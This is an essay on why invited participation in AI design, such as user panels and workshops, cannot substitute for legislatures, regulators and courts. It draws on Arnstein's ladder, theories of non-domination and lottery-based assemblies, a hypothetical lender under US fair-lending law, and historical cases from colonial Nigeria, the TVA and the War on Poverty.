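# Why community participation cannot replace democratic governance and regulation of AI: the argument and the evidence

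## What is the claim that participation cannot replace democratic governance of AI?

Participatory AI means involving people outside the development team, especially those affected by an AI system, in designing, training, evaluating or governing it. Participants may be paid workers who label images, customers on a review panel, residents at a public meeting about police software, or speakers of a small language who build their own translation tools. AI companies and public agencies have adopted such methods, but critics argue that even well-run participation cannot do the job of legislatures, regulators and courts.

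Part of the difficulty is that "participation" covers many different practices. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, reviewed the field, called the search for a single definition futile, and sorted projects by purpose instead. Some projects use participants to improve a component. For example, the makers of ImageNet, an image collection that many researchers use to train and test computer vision, had over 49,000 online workers check its roughly 14 million pictures. Other projects bring users into the design process through surveys or focus groups, while the organisation keeps control of the agenda. A rarer type starts from a community's own needs, and its participants may conclude that nobody should build the system. In one such project, in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept the data out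 of corporate control.

Data & Society's policy brief *Democratizing AI* (2023) uses a narrower definition, under which participation must offer the people a system is most likely to affect some influence over its design and deployment, including decision-making power. By that definition, a focus group whose advice the company may ignore is not participation. The broad definition suits the dispute better because people are arguing about such focus groups, and a definition that requires decision-making power would partly settle the question in advance.

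Democratic governance means that decisions are made by, or answerable to, bodies that citizens authorise as equals and can remove, under rules that courts can enforce. Regulation means binding rules made under public authority, with penalties for breaking them. The two overlap, but regulation is not always democratic, since a dictatorship can also regulate. In a democracy, an unelected agency's rules have democratic standing because an elected legislature gave the agency its powers and can take them back.

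These institutions provide several things that an invited panel lacks by default. Elections give every adult citizen an equal vote, including people nobody would think to invite. Statutes bind every firm in a market, including those that would never volunteer. Inspectors, prosecutors and judges can force compliance. People on the losing side can appeal against a ruling or vote the lawmakers out. Governments provide all this unevenly, and some barely provide it at all.

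### Arnstein's ladder

The standard tool for judging participation comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks the ways officials involve residents by how much power residents get over the result. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and took most of her examples from that programme and its predecessors.

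| Rung | What residents get | One of Arnstein's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on rubber-stamp committees meant to win their support | Minority subcommittees in urban renewal that served mostly as letterheads |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their own supposed faults | A father complained that a hospital had sent his dying baby home; the local anti-poverty board invited him to child-care sessions |
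| 3. Informing | Facts, with no channel for reply | Black residents in Providence objected to an unequal split of playgrounds and got a lecture on costs per square foot |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that anyone will act on it | Officials in New Haven asked a crowd for a show of hands on whether it wanted a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Some influence as advisers, while officials keep the right to decide | Most Model Cities advisory committees |
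| 6. Partnership | A negotiated share of the decisions | Philadelphia residents won 5 of 11 seats on the policy committee |
| 7. Delegated power | The dominant say over a plan or programme | A New Haven neighbourhood held 11 of 21 board seats and most of the planning grant |
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | Poor farmers in Alabama ran a ten-county marketing cooperative through an elected board |

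Manipulation and therapy she called non-participation. Informing, consultation and placation were tokenism, and only partnership, delegated power and citizen control counted as citizen power.

Arnstein wrote that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Residents go to three or five meetings a week and officials can claim to have considered every side, but the same people benefit as before. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power with residents to some significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the negotiation. Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder of participation was crude, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither residents nor officials form a single bloc.

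The ladder is hard to use in defense of elected government, though. No Model City could reach the top rung because the elected city council had final approval, which Arnstein treated as a limit on citizen power. She also quoted Adam Walinsky's case that representation had failed the poor: Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people, got its first member of Congress only in 1968, and only after a lawsuit. So the ladder can show that a company's user panel has little power, but whether a legislature has a better right to decide needs a separate argument.

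### The claim and its authors

In a section on the limits of participation, Birhane and colleagues briefly argue that a process set up by a private body or a parallel institution "cannot stand in for democratic politics", and that participatory AI should neither aspire to that role nor appear to fill it. Their reason is that citizens of a democracy hold rights, decision-makers answer to them, and authority ultimately rests with them. (Someone at a company's workshop has whatever standing the company chooses to grant.) They argue that this difference matters most for questions of significant public concern and for coercive acts such as law enforcement, which need a stronger kind of legitimacy.

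The argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper and is partly circular, since it holds that participation is not the best mechanism for decisions that democratic institutions make better. Political philosophers have done the harder work of explaining why an invitation to participate does not confer authority. The objection is also narrower than the slogan suggests. It applies to private processes and parallel institutions, so it does not cover a public hearing that a statute requires before a council votes.

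The people making this argument want participation to grow as a part of AI development, above all for the communities that AI harms most, but they worry that hype about its role will make it less effective. Three of the seven authors worked at DeepMind and three at Google, and the lead author, Abeba Birhane, did the work during an internship at DeepMind.

This claim is often confused with a different complaint about "participation-washing", which means calling a process participatory when participants have little or no influence on the outcome. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, where they distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who sorts photos to pass a website's "are you human?" test is doing unpaid labelling work and may not know it. Consultation means a short workshop or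 design sprint. Participation as justice, in their sense, requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and they doubted that a company selling machine-learning products could sustain one. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares this gradation with Arnstein's ladder, and the two match closely.

Participation-washing is dishonest, and a company can fix it by stating plainly that its panel only advises. The panel would still have no authority over anybody, so the argument from democratic standing also applies to sincere processes, which the charge of washing does not cover.

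### Three claims in one

"Participation cannot replace democratic governance" bundles together three claims that call for different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that invited processes lack the authority of law. This is a matter of principle, so no survey of workshops could confirm or refute it. If it is true, it holds even when a company carries out every recommendation its panel makes.

Another part of the claim is that participants seldom get to decide. Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on participatory AI and found that most of it informs or consults people, while little of it shares or hands over control. They added that many papers make it hard to judge how much power participants had. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, found a piecemeal approach that gave participants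 no decision-making power. Practice in the labs may have changed since then. An undated commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details of implementation. It warns that "We consulted the community" can later become a justification for deployment.

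The displacement claim is that running participatory processes can delay or weaken regulation. In *From inclusion to illusion*, Corsi, Melis and colleagues (2025) argue that participation may become a form of ethics-washing, the use of ethical language for show. They note that organisations have used ethics codes to delay or deter legislation. Extending this point from ethics codes to user panels is an analogy, and the paper is conceptual, with no case studies. To establish displacement, someone would have to show that a participatory process caused a law to come later or be weaker, which is difficult.

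Strictly, the conclusion that participation cannot replace democratic governance requires only the claim about authority. A critic who rejects that claim can still object to today's panels because participants don't decide, but that objection no longer applies once a company lets them decide. An advisory panel with no authority looks fairly harmless, perhaps useful, unless the displacement claim is true. In that case, even a good panel does harm, largely to people who had no part in it.

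### A lender and its user panel

In a hypothetical case, a consumer lender builds a model to score loan applicants and invites thirty of its borrowers to spend two weekends examining it. The engineers explain how it works. The borrowers ask for plainer rejection letters, get them, and vote 24 to 6 to approve the model. Among many other things, the model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, and some months later it rejects a woman who spent two years at home with small children.

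The comparison is with the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids any creditor to discriminate against any applicant on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that writes the detailed rules under the Act, states in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that Congress passed the Act in 1974 to cover sex and marital status and widened it in 1976.

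The lender picked the thirty members of its user panel from people it had already lent money to, so the woman it rejected could not take part. But she can vote for Congress, like other adult citizens, and she can send the CFPB comments on its proposed rules.

The panel's vote binds the lender only as long as the lender wants it to, but public regulation also gives people less say over decisions than the textbook version suggests. When the CFPB proposed in November 2025 to narrow its rules under the Act, it received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and in April 2026 it adopted the rule as proposed. "Policy cannot override the law," the CFPB replied to objections on policy grounds. Those commenters were on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, roughly level with the thirty borrowers. However, the law required the CFPB to invite comments, and its answers are on the public record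 for a court to examine.

Nobody can sue over the panel's vote, but under the Act an applicant can sue a creditor that discriminates against her. The creditor owes her actual damages, and a private lender may also owe punitive damages. The U.S. Code caps punitive damages at $10,000 in an individual case and, in a class action, at $500,000 or 1 per cent of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. Those are small sums for a large bank. A successful applicant also recovers her legal costs, and she generally has five years in which to sue. Federal agencies also enforce the Act, and the Attorney General can sue a lender over a pattern of violations, as set out in the CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*.

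Her own case has become harder, however. The CFPB's earlier rules recognised an "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral factor in a credit-scoring system if it disadvantaged one group more than others. Such factors could include employment gaps, which mothers may be more likely to have. The April 2026 rule removed the test. Unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the Act, she would have to show that the lender treated her worse because of her sex, for instance by deliberately using employment gaps as a proxy for it. She may also have a claim under state law, since the Act leaves state laws on credit discrimination in force unless they conflict with it, and the CFPB cannot override a state law that protects applicants better.

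The panel is easier to undo than the Act or the CFPB's rule. The lender can dissolve the panel by email, or retrain the model the week after the panel votes. Repealing the Act would take a vote of Congress. A new statute, a new rulemaking or a court judgment could overturn the CFPB's rule. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the rule's changes, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

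A victory might still come too late for the woman in the example, because the Act protects a creditor that followed an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. It gives no such protection to a lender that cites its user panel's approval.

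## Why might an invited process lack the authority of a law?

The lender could greatly improve its user panel by inviting people it had turned down, paying everyone for their time and promising in advance to follow the vote. A critic could still say that the rejected applicant has no duty to accept the panel's decision. The critic's reasons come from political philosophy, and most are older than AI.

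"Authority" can mean two things here. A decision has legal authority if courts will enforce it, and the panel's vote has none. Legitimate authority is harder to pin down. Roughly, a decision has it when the people who lost have good reason to treat the matter as settled for now, even if they think the outcome is wrong. The critics mean legitimate authority. Spelled out in steps, the short argument from Birhane and colleagues runs as follows:

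1. Citizens have a right to take part in deciding the rules they live under. Participants have an invitation, which the convenor can shape or withdraw.
2. Decisions that coerce people, or reach far into their lives, need stronger validation than an invitation gives.
3. So an invited process cannot settle those decisions.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for letting the people whom AI affects, rather than experts in ethics, choose the norms it should follow. The first is that the decisions may turn out better, and the second is that it prevents illegitimate authority or coercion. The argument about invitations rests on the second reason. A company therefore can't rebut it by showing that its panel gave excellent advice, because expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to impose a decision on others.

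### Who controls the invitation

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) develops the point about invitations in detail, drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit. For Pettit, freedom means non-domination, which is when nobody else can interfere in your life at their own discretion. The usual illustration is a benevolent dictator who treats the subjects well. They are still unfree, because they have no guarantee of good treatment next year and no means of securing it.

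Maas and Moreno Inglés apply this to AI. They argue that a system that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, or what people see online, has power over those people. Its developers and the organisations that deploy it share that power because their choices shaped the system. The developers also choose whom to consult and which answers to use. People affected by the system can't make the developers invite them, or take their advice if they are invited. Consulting people in a workshop therefore leaves the developers with as much power as they had before.

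Some critics compare participatory workshops to voluntary ethics guidelines, which have a poor record partly because each company does better by ignoring them, even if all would gain if everyone complied. These critics also liken developers to dictators, but they acknowledge that this may seem extreme to some readers and defend only a weaker form of the comparison.

Companies have dropped or bypassed their advisers several times, and *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) lists some of the cases. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to certain members. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after a change of owner. Members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned en masse because the company had not consulted them about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. These bodies were made up of experts and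 outside organisations, and a panel of ordinary users would presumably be even easier to dismiss.

The premise is somewhat overstated, though. A company can bind itself by writing the panel's powers into a contract or its articles of association, and then it could no longer dissolve the panel by email. It would still have chosen the members and the question, and people outside the contract would have no claim under it. The comparison with a dictator is also weaker where people can easily leave. A borrower who dislikes one lender may find another, so how far the lender dominates her depends on how good her alternatives are. A town that picks which residents to hear, and on which topics, also has the same kind of control over them as a company has over its panel, at least until the next election.

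Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to give participation "teeth" by making it compulsory. The recitals of the EU's AI Act only encourage companies to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" or "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the companies. Maas and Moreno Inglés doubt that a statute could name the right participants or fix their number, since even two hospitals in the same country may diagnose and treat patients differently. Instead, the law would require the design process to include an independent person or body trained in stakeholder involvement. This person or body would suggest whom to invite and check that the developers took the input seriously. Developers would have to disclose what they heard and what they did about it, and participants could contest the result.

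These duties would turn an invitation into something closer to a right. But Maas and Moreno Inglés also hold that real control includes the power to refuse a system altogether, and their proposal contains no veto. Some critics doubt that legal duties to consult are enough. The proposal also relies on a legislature to define who has a say and to enforce it, so participation would depend on regulation rather than replace it.

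Maas and Moreno Inglés would also change who owns AI. A few companies hold most of the computing power that large systems need, and deals by companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. The alternatives they discuss include platform cooperatives, which workers or users own together, and James Muldoon's "platform socialism", which would place ownership of digital assets at the smallest workable level, from local to global. They concede that there is no clear roadmap yet. Cooperative ownership would also still exclude some of the people a system affects. If borrowers owned the lender, they could vote out its managers, but a woman whose application it rejected would not be an owner.

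Cohen and Suzor put less weight on including people in corporate AI governance than on public contestability, meaning that outsiders can collectively challenge a decision and the company has to respond. Invited panels provide little of this because the company sets the agenda and may leave out whatever threatens its business. People who can start a challenge themselves can raise those subjects without waiting for the company to do so.

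They name three conditions for it:

- People need ways to organise. Most existing procedures for appealing against an AI system's output handle one complaint at a time.
- Somebody inside or near the company must be able to check its executives without fear of dismissal, such as an auditor whose post the law protects.
- The public needs information that the company doesn't control, for example from independent audits, public reports of incidents, or rights of access like those in freedom-of-information laws.

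OpenAI's crisis in late 2023 shows how hard it is to divide power inside a company. The non-profit board charged with guarding the company's public mission dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff and investors objected, Altman returned, and most of the board resigned. Cohen and Suzor fault the board for not giving clear reasons, which made its decision look arbitrary to outsiders.

Governments also resist challenge, but people usually have more ways to challenge them. Australia's robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. It came to light through complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistle-blower, class actions, an Ombudsman's investigation and several Senate inquiries. A Royal Commission followed. None of these challengers needed an invitation from the department, but most relied on an existing law or public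 office, and a company's critics often lack both. Cohen and Suzor think directors could voluntarily adopt some of their proposals, but others, such as new rights to sue, require lawmakers.

### Does AI coerce anyone?

Himmelreich (2022) is a well-known critic of the premise about coercion. *Against "Democratizing AI"* opposes the demand that more people take a larger part in more decisions about AI. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his case, participation takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions. Coercive power, pervasive effects and involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify participation despite these drawbacks, but he thinks AI adds nothing new in any of these respects. He argues that courts and public agencies coerced people before they used software, that the pervasive effects people blame on AI come from underlying social structures, and that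 AI does not draw people into new forms of cooperation.

Himmelreich favours a deliberative approach to governing AI and wants to fix the shortcomings of existing democratic institutions. This puts him close to the critics who think participation can't replace those institutions, but his objection also threatens their argument. If a company's decisions about its AI coerce nobody, they may not need public validation, and in that case nobody can blame a user panel for failing to provide it.

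Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people cannot opt out. Medicine, finance and the courts use AI so widely that nobody can avoid it while living an ordinary life in a modern digital society. They concede that a single application may create no new coercion, but say that there is coercion at the level of society as a whole. They also deny that social structures alone explain AI's effects. For instance, someone who builds a system has to decide what "fair" means, and different definitions favour different groups.

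This stretches the word "coercion" a long way. Unlike a state collecting taxes, a bank scoring a loan application does not threaten anyone with penalties. The point about opting out works better as a point about dependence. If every lender in a region bought the same scoring model, nobody would be forcing a rejected applicant to do anything, but she could not borrow without a passing score from a model she had no say in. Pettit's theory is about this kind of power, which seems reason enough for some public control.

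However, the spread of AI through finance, medicine and the courts is a poor reason for company panels. If that spread is the problem, a rule that covers every lender can do much more about it than a panel at one firm.

Himmelreich's objection also doesn't affect the clearest cases. Police forces and welfare offices already needed democratic backing for what they do to people, and that includes using a tool that changes whom officers stop or whose benefits officials cut. So the premise about coercion holds for most government uses of AI that decide how people are treated. It is plausible for credit, housing and jobs when people have few alternatives. It fails for matters like a chatbot's tone, which a company may decide with or without a panel.

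In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer eight sceptical arguments that they regard as misconceptions, and note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. That disagreement explains some of the dispute between Himmelreich and his critics. Himmelreich argues against broad, direct participation, while Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that its costs are high and would involve representative groups instead of everybody. They would still need to explain what entitles a small group to represent everyone else.

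### Can a lottery supply what an invitation lacks?

A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lot to mirror a population, that studies an issue and makes recommendations. An organiser who chooses participants this way gives up some control over who is invited. If a lottery can give the group the right to decide for everyone, then some invited processes can settle questions about what people may be forced to do, and the argument fails.

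Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks an invited process can have the authority of a law. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argued that elections favour people who are already rich, well connected or charismatic, whereas a lottery gives every citizen the same chance of holding power. She would give lawmaking to randomly selected assemblies of between 150 and about a thousand people, and let other citizens submit proposals and call referendums. In *Politics without politicians* (2026), she again calls for civic lotteries to select everyday people to govern for a limited time.

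Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objected in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that a mini-public with the power to decide asks everyone else to defer blindly. Critics interpreted "blindly" in several ways, so Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, defined blind deference as deferring to someone with no reason to expect their decisions to match those you would have made yourself with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who knows nothing about pensions can back a party that shares her values without doing so.

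In Lafont's view, blind deference is undemocratic even when citizens consent to it. If citizens freely authorised a dictator to make every political decision, they wouldn't be living in a democracy, even if they kept the right to change their minds. If she is right, a company can't make its panel democratic by getting users to tick a box that accepts whatever the panel decides.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that a random sample thinks as the public does only at the start, so the public can't rely on that likeness when deciding whether to trust the sample's conclusions. Members arrive with roughly the same spread of opinions as the population, but many change their minds as they study the evidence, which is the purpose of the exercise. By the end they resemble experts on the issue more than they resemble the public, most of whom have heard none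 of the evidence. On a contested issue the members also disagree with each other, and Lafont says a citizen who did not take part has no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority.

That last step seems too strong. If a random panel splits 65 to 35 after hearing the evidence, a citizen who knows nothing else about how she would have reacted would more likely than not have sided with the 65. Lafont grants that someone who defers to majority rule because it most often gets her what she wants is not deferring blindly. But many citizens know more about how they would have reacted. Someone whose religion or livelihood puts her in a minority on the issue has good reason to expect the panel to decide against her, and its decision would still bind her.

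In a 2022 symposium on Landemore's book, the political scientist Christopher Achen pointed out that most people chosen by lottery decline the seat. In Iceland 80 per cent refused, and in Canada and the Netherlands well over 90 per cent did. Well-educated people ended up with more than double their proper share of seats in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Landemore answered that quotas, pay and childcare correct much of this, and that elected chambers are far more skewed towards rich, educated men. She has a point about parliaments, but voters can remove members of parliament. Ethan Leib, a law professor, asked what could replace that power when nobody elected the members.

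Joshua Cohen, another contributor, noted that elected institutions had authorised all of Landemore's modern examples, so it is hard to tell how they would have worked on their own. Landemore agreed that no modern, large-scale democracy has done without elections, though she cited ancient Athens, which filled most political offices by lot. She is a leading advocate of selection by lot, but she does not think it is enough by itself, and wrote that mass referendums "are required for the legitimacy of the whole system".

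Both theories suggest that a panel convened by a company lacks the authority of a law. Lafont would say that people outside the panel have no reason to expect it to make decisions they could endorse, though its findings might usefully inform public debate. Landemore's case rests on every member of a political community having an equal chance of selection, and on the whole community being able to vote on important questions. A lender that draws names from its customer list meets neither condition. She does suggest that some online communities, such as those built around cryptocurrencies, could govern themselves by lottery. That might give members authority over each other, but not over people who never joined.

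They disagree about a panel that a parliament convenes. Lafont accepts mini-publics that help the wider public to decide. A minority could cite one as evidence that people come to share its view once they have heard the facts, which would put pressure on a settled majority. She even accepts giving them some power to decide, as in a Belgian proposal under which citizens would choose the topics, a mini-public would examine them and parliament would have to consider whatever survived. The Flemish Parliament voted that bill down. But she rejects a panel whose decisions become law without passing through the public.

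Pettit, whose idea of non-domination underlies the case against developers, has been more willing to delegate. He proposed that parliament appoint a commission, partly representative of the people as a whole, to oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians win votes by calling for harsher punishment after a shocking crime. Lafont replied that a better-informed public would be a more lasting protection. Her example is the death penalty, which most Europeans now reject so firmly that she doubts any politician could bring it back.

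Landemore would go further than either and move lawmaking power from elected bodies to bodies drawn by lot. She warns that adding citizens' assemblies without reducing the powers of parliaments could lead to conflicts of legitimacy and paralysis. Some of this conflict arose in France, where the Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 randomly selected people. *Conflicts of Legitimacies in Representative Institutions*, a study of parliamentary hearings and political reactions in 2020, found signs that elected representatives felt threatened. The convention's members did not agree on whom they represented. According to figures from Landemore's book that Leib cites, 35 per cent said they spoke only for themselves, and 22 of the 150 said they spoke for the public.

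The criminal jury is the best counterexample to the claim that invited processes always lack authority. Twelve strangers whom a court summons by lot can send someone to prison, and few people doubt their authority to do so. Leib attributes this authority to the jury's place inside a court, which defines its task, supervises its work and can correct some of its mistakes. An elected parliament could similarly authorize a mini-public on AI, for instance by passing a law that lets the mini-public put a bill on the parliamentary agenda or send a question to a referendum. Its members would then hold an office with legal powers, and voters who disliked the arrangement could elect a parliament to repeal it. The lender cannot give its thirty borrowers such powers, however generous its terms.

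## What did participation do to accountability before AI?

An invited process that lacks authority may still leave courts, elections and regulators working as before. Governments and companies tried participation long before AI, in cases ranging from colonial Nigeria to Brazilian city budgets, and the evidence on whether it weakens these institutions is mixed. The cases differ in who convened the process, who kept the power to decide, and whether people gained or lost formal ways to hold the decision-maker to account, such as voting it out, suing it or auditing its books.

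### Ruling through chiefs

Britain governed much of its African empire through local chiefs, a system called indirect rule. Birhane and colleagues cite this as participation that served colonial power. Frederick Lugard, its best-known theorist, governed Northern Nigeria and later all of Nigeria. In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1926), he explained how the system worked in the Muslim emirates of the north.

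An emir supervised his own courts, appointed his headmen and allocated land. A British official, the Resident, advised him. On general policy the Resident's advice "must be followed", but the emir gave the orders to his subordinates as his own. The governor fixed the general rate of tax and village heads collected it, so to the taxpayer it looked like a tax from his own ruler. In what Lugard called the advanced communities, half the tax revenue stayed in a local treasury. The governor kept control of armed force, taxation and lawmaking. He could also depose a chief or refuse to confirm a new one.

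Lugard believed that ordinary people were better off under this arrangement. He wrote that the emirs' subjects had suffered slave raids and constant extortion before the British conquest, and that a district officer would now stop illegal levies. He considered elected councils but rejected them because he thought the small educated class could not represent so many peoples with different languages.

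But the checks he described made the chief answerable to the governor above him. The chief swore an oath to the Crown and received a staff of office, which showed the peasantry that his power came from the government. Intriguing against the chief was an offence. Even the governor's oversight had gaps, because colonial auditors had no control over the local treasuries, which had built up reserves of £486,654 by 1919. Lugard conceded that in some places the Resident, not the chief, might be spending the money, without supervision from his own superiors. His remedy was a simple annual budget for the governor to approve.

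Lugard himself said African autocracy had been "modified by a substantial expression of the popular will" and limited by custom. A chief who owed his position to the governor had less reason to respect either. The effect was clearest in the south-east, where many Igbo communities had no chiefs, so the British appointed some. According to AM Digital's *Sub Contracting Empire*, these "warrant chiefs" often used their power for private gain, though some communities publicly shamed and then ignored them. An encyclopedia entry, *Dual Mandate, Africa*, calls indirect rule in Igboland a total failure because the chiefs had no legitimacy. In 1929 thousands of women there rose against the warrant chiefs and a feared new tax. Colonial forces shot about fifty of them dead, and the government afterwards dismantled the warrant chief system.

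Calling this participation is a stretch, because the chiefs were salaried officials of the colonial administration, nobody consulted the peasants, and there was no elected body to displace. But the case does show that giving local people real power can make a government less accountable. The emirs had courts, land and budgets, far more than any user panel has, and they answered to London's representative for how they used them.

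### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had much better democratic credentials. Congress created it in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. A three-member board appointed by the president made the final decisions. David Lilienthal, one of the board's first members, promised a "grass roots" agency that would work through local institutions.

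The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. The book popularised the term "co-optation", by which Selznick meant bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to its stability. He distinguished two forms, which Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, sets side by side:

- In formal co-optation, the organisation needs to look legitimate or needs a channel to the public. It gives people visible positions, and they share the responsibility for its decisions without much power over them.
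- In informal co-optation, the organisation adjusts to a group that is strong enough to hurt it. That group gets real influence, usually without any public acknowledgement.

Selznick found both at the TVA. Farmers joined county associations that helped run trials of the agency's fertiliser, but they had little say over policy. The agency handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, the lobby of the better-off farmers, and their support helped the TVA survive in a region where it had powerful enemies. In return, the TVA's agricultural staff took the colleges' side inside the agency. They opposed other New Deal bodies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers, and they got the agency to abandon its policy of keeping broad strips of reservoir shore in public ownership. Black farmers and Black colleges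 got very little from the programme.

In Selznick's account, informal co-optation did more harm than the formal kind, which is what critics of AI panels mostly worry about. The colleges had too much influence, and voters who disliked the results could not easily tell who was responsible. Something similar would happen if a company dropped a safety test because its largest customers objected, while its user panel debated the chatbot's tone.

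*Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) attributes the TVA's loss of accountability since its early years to changes in its funding and structure, so the grass roots should not be blamed for it. The paper acknowledges that early critics found few defined channels through which local people could influence the agency, which now supplies power to ten million people. But later changes made it harder for anyone to steer. In 1959 Congress let the TVA pay for its power system by selling bonds, so it no longer had to request money every year, and in 1998 Congress ended the agency's remaining appropriations. Amendments in 2005 made the board more like a private company's and weakened the president's control over the agency. Other decisions reduced the bargaining power of the local utilities that buy its electricity. When Bristol, a town in Virginia, left for a cheaper supplier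 in the 1990s, the TVA threatened legal action and tried to poach the town's industrial customers.

So control from above and public influence from below declined together, and Welton and colleagues want to restore both, with a stronger board and more public participation in planning. Their evidence suggests the two are compatible. Selznick's case study covers one programme, mainly in its first decade. It shows that co-optation distorted that programme, but not that participation undermined the whole institution.

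### "Maximum feasible participation"

The Community Action Program drew the loudest complaints from elected politicians that participation had displaced them. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the main law of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, paid for local agencies to fight poverty with the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. A federal office awarded the grants and could withhold them, local boards chose the projects, and city governments had no veto. By 1968 there were more than 1,600 agencies in two-thirds of the country's counties, according to *History of the Community Service Block Grant* by INCAA, a community action association. Some were city departments, others were private non-profits, and residents controlled a few.

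In some cities the agencies' work led to protests, class actions against state and federal agencies, and demands that poor people have seats on every body that dealt with poverty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Community Action Program*. Mayors found that the federal government was funding their opponents. The *Community Action Network* page on LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists Richard Daley, the mayor of Chicago, and Senator Richard Russell of Georgia among those who objected to sharing power with poor neighbourhoods.

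The mayors wanted to keep control, but they also had a reasonable objection about democracy. Several cities held elections for the poor's seats on the boards, and hardly anyone voted. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had helped draft the Act, reported turnouts of 0.7 per cent in Los Angeles, 2.4 per cent in Boston and 5 per cent in Kansas City in *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969). A mayor elected with several hundred thousand votes could reasonably ask whom these board members represented. Russell had less standing to ask, because he led the Senate's opposition to civil rights laws and owed his seat to elections in which Georgia had kept most Black citizens from voting.

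Elected officials regained control in two ways. Congress earmarked more of the money for programmes that were easier to manage, such as Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children. Then, in December 1967, it rewrote the community action part of the Act. The stated basic purpose was now a "better focusing" of public and private resources, so that people on low incomes could gain the skills to support themselves. The Green Amendment, named after Representative Edith Green, let state and local governments choose an organisation as their area's official agency. Public officials received a third of the seats on each board, and most of the seats left after those for officials and the poor went to business, labour, religious and welfare groups.

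The law guaranteed at least a third of the seats to democratically chosen representatives of the poor, but officials and private-sector members could now outvote residents. LittleSis therefore describes the result as an end to the citizen participation movement, which is too strong as a reading of the law. Most local governments left the existing agency in place, but its staff now knew that city hall could replace them. According to the entry, the programme declined quickly after 1967, while activists moved to organisations that didn't depend on federal money.

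Community action substituted for democratic governance only briefly and in part. The agencies bypassed elected city governments for about three years, but an elected Congress had set them up and later restricted them. Meanwhile, the lawsuits made welfare offices more accountable to the people who depended on them.

### Participation as a condition of aid

From the 1980s, aid agencies increasingly asked villagers to help plan the projects meant for them, but donors and national ministries convened the meetings and kept control of the budget. Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari collected the case against this practice in *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001). They and their contributors asked whether outside facilitators override decision-making processes that people already regard as legitimate, whether group meetings favour those who are already powerful, and whether participatory methods have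 displaced methods that would work better.

The most useful account of how this happens is David Mosse's chapter on a British-funded farming project in western India that he had worked on. Villagers at its planning exercises asked largely for things they believed the project could deliver, and staff recorded these as local needs. The project could then present what it was already equipped to do as a response to the community. The villagers had good reason to ask for what they might get, so nobody had to falsify anything. An AI company that asks users to choose among features it already plans to build would produce the same kind of evidence.

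Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao tested such criticisms against much more evidence in *Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank report that drew on nearly 500 studies. The Bank alone had put about $85 billion into local participatory development over the previous decade. Participants in these projects tended to be wealthier, better educated and better connected than their neighbours, and were more likely to be men. Elite capture, in which powerful local people take the benefits for themselves, tended to be worse in remote, poor or very unequal places and where few people could read. The central state is often weakest in these places, and a donor might most want local people there to do the state's job.

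Mansuri and Rao found that local participation works best when a responsive state backs it with money, information and supervision, and that it increases the need for strong central institutions. The usual argument for relying on communities instead of the state is that the state is absent or corrupt, but such a state is unlikely to provide that backing.

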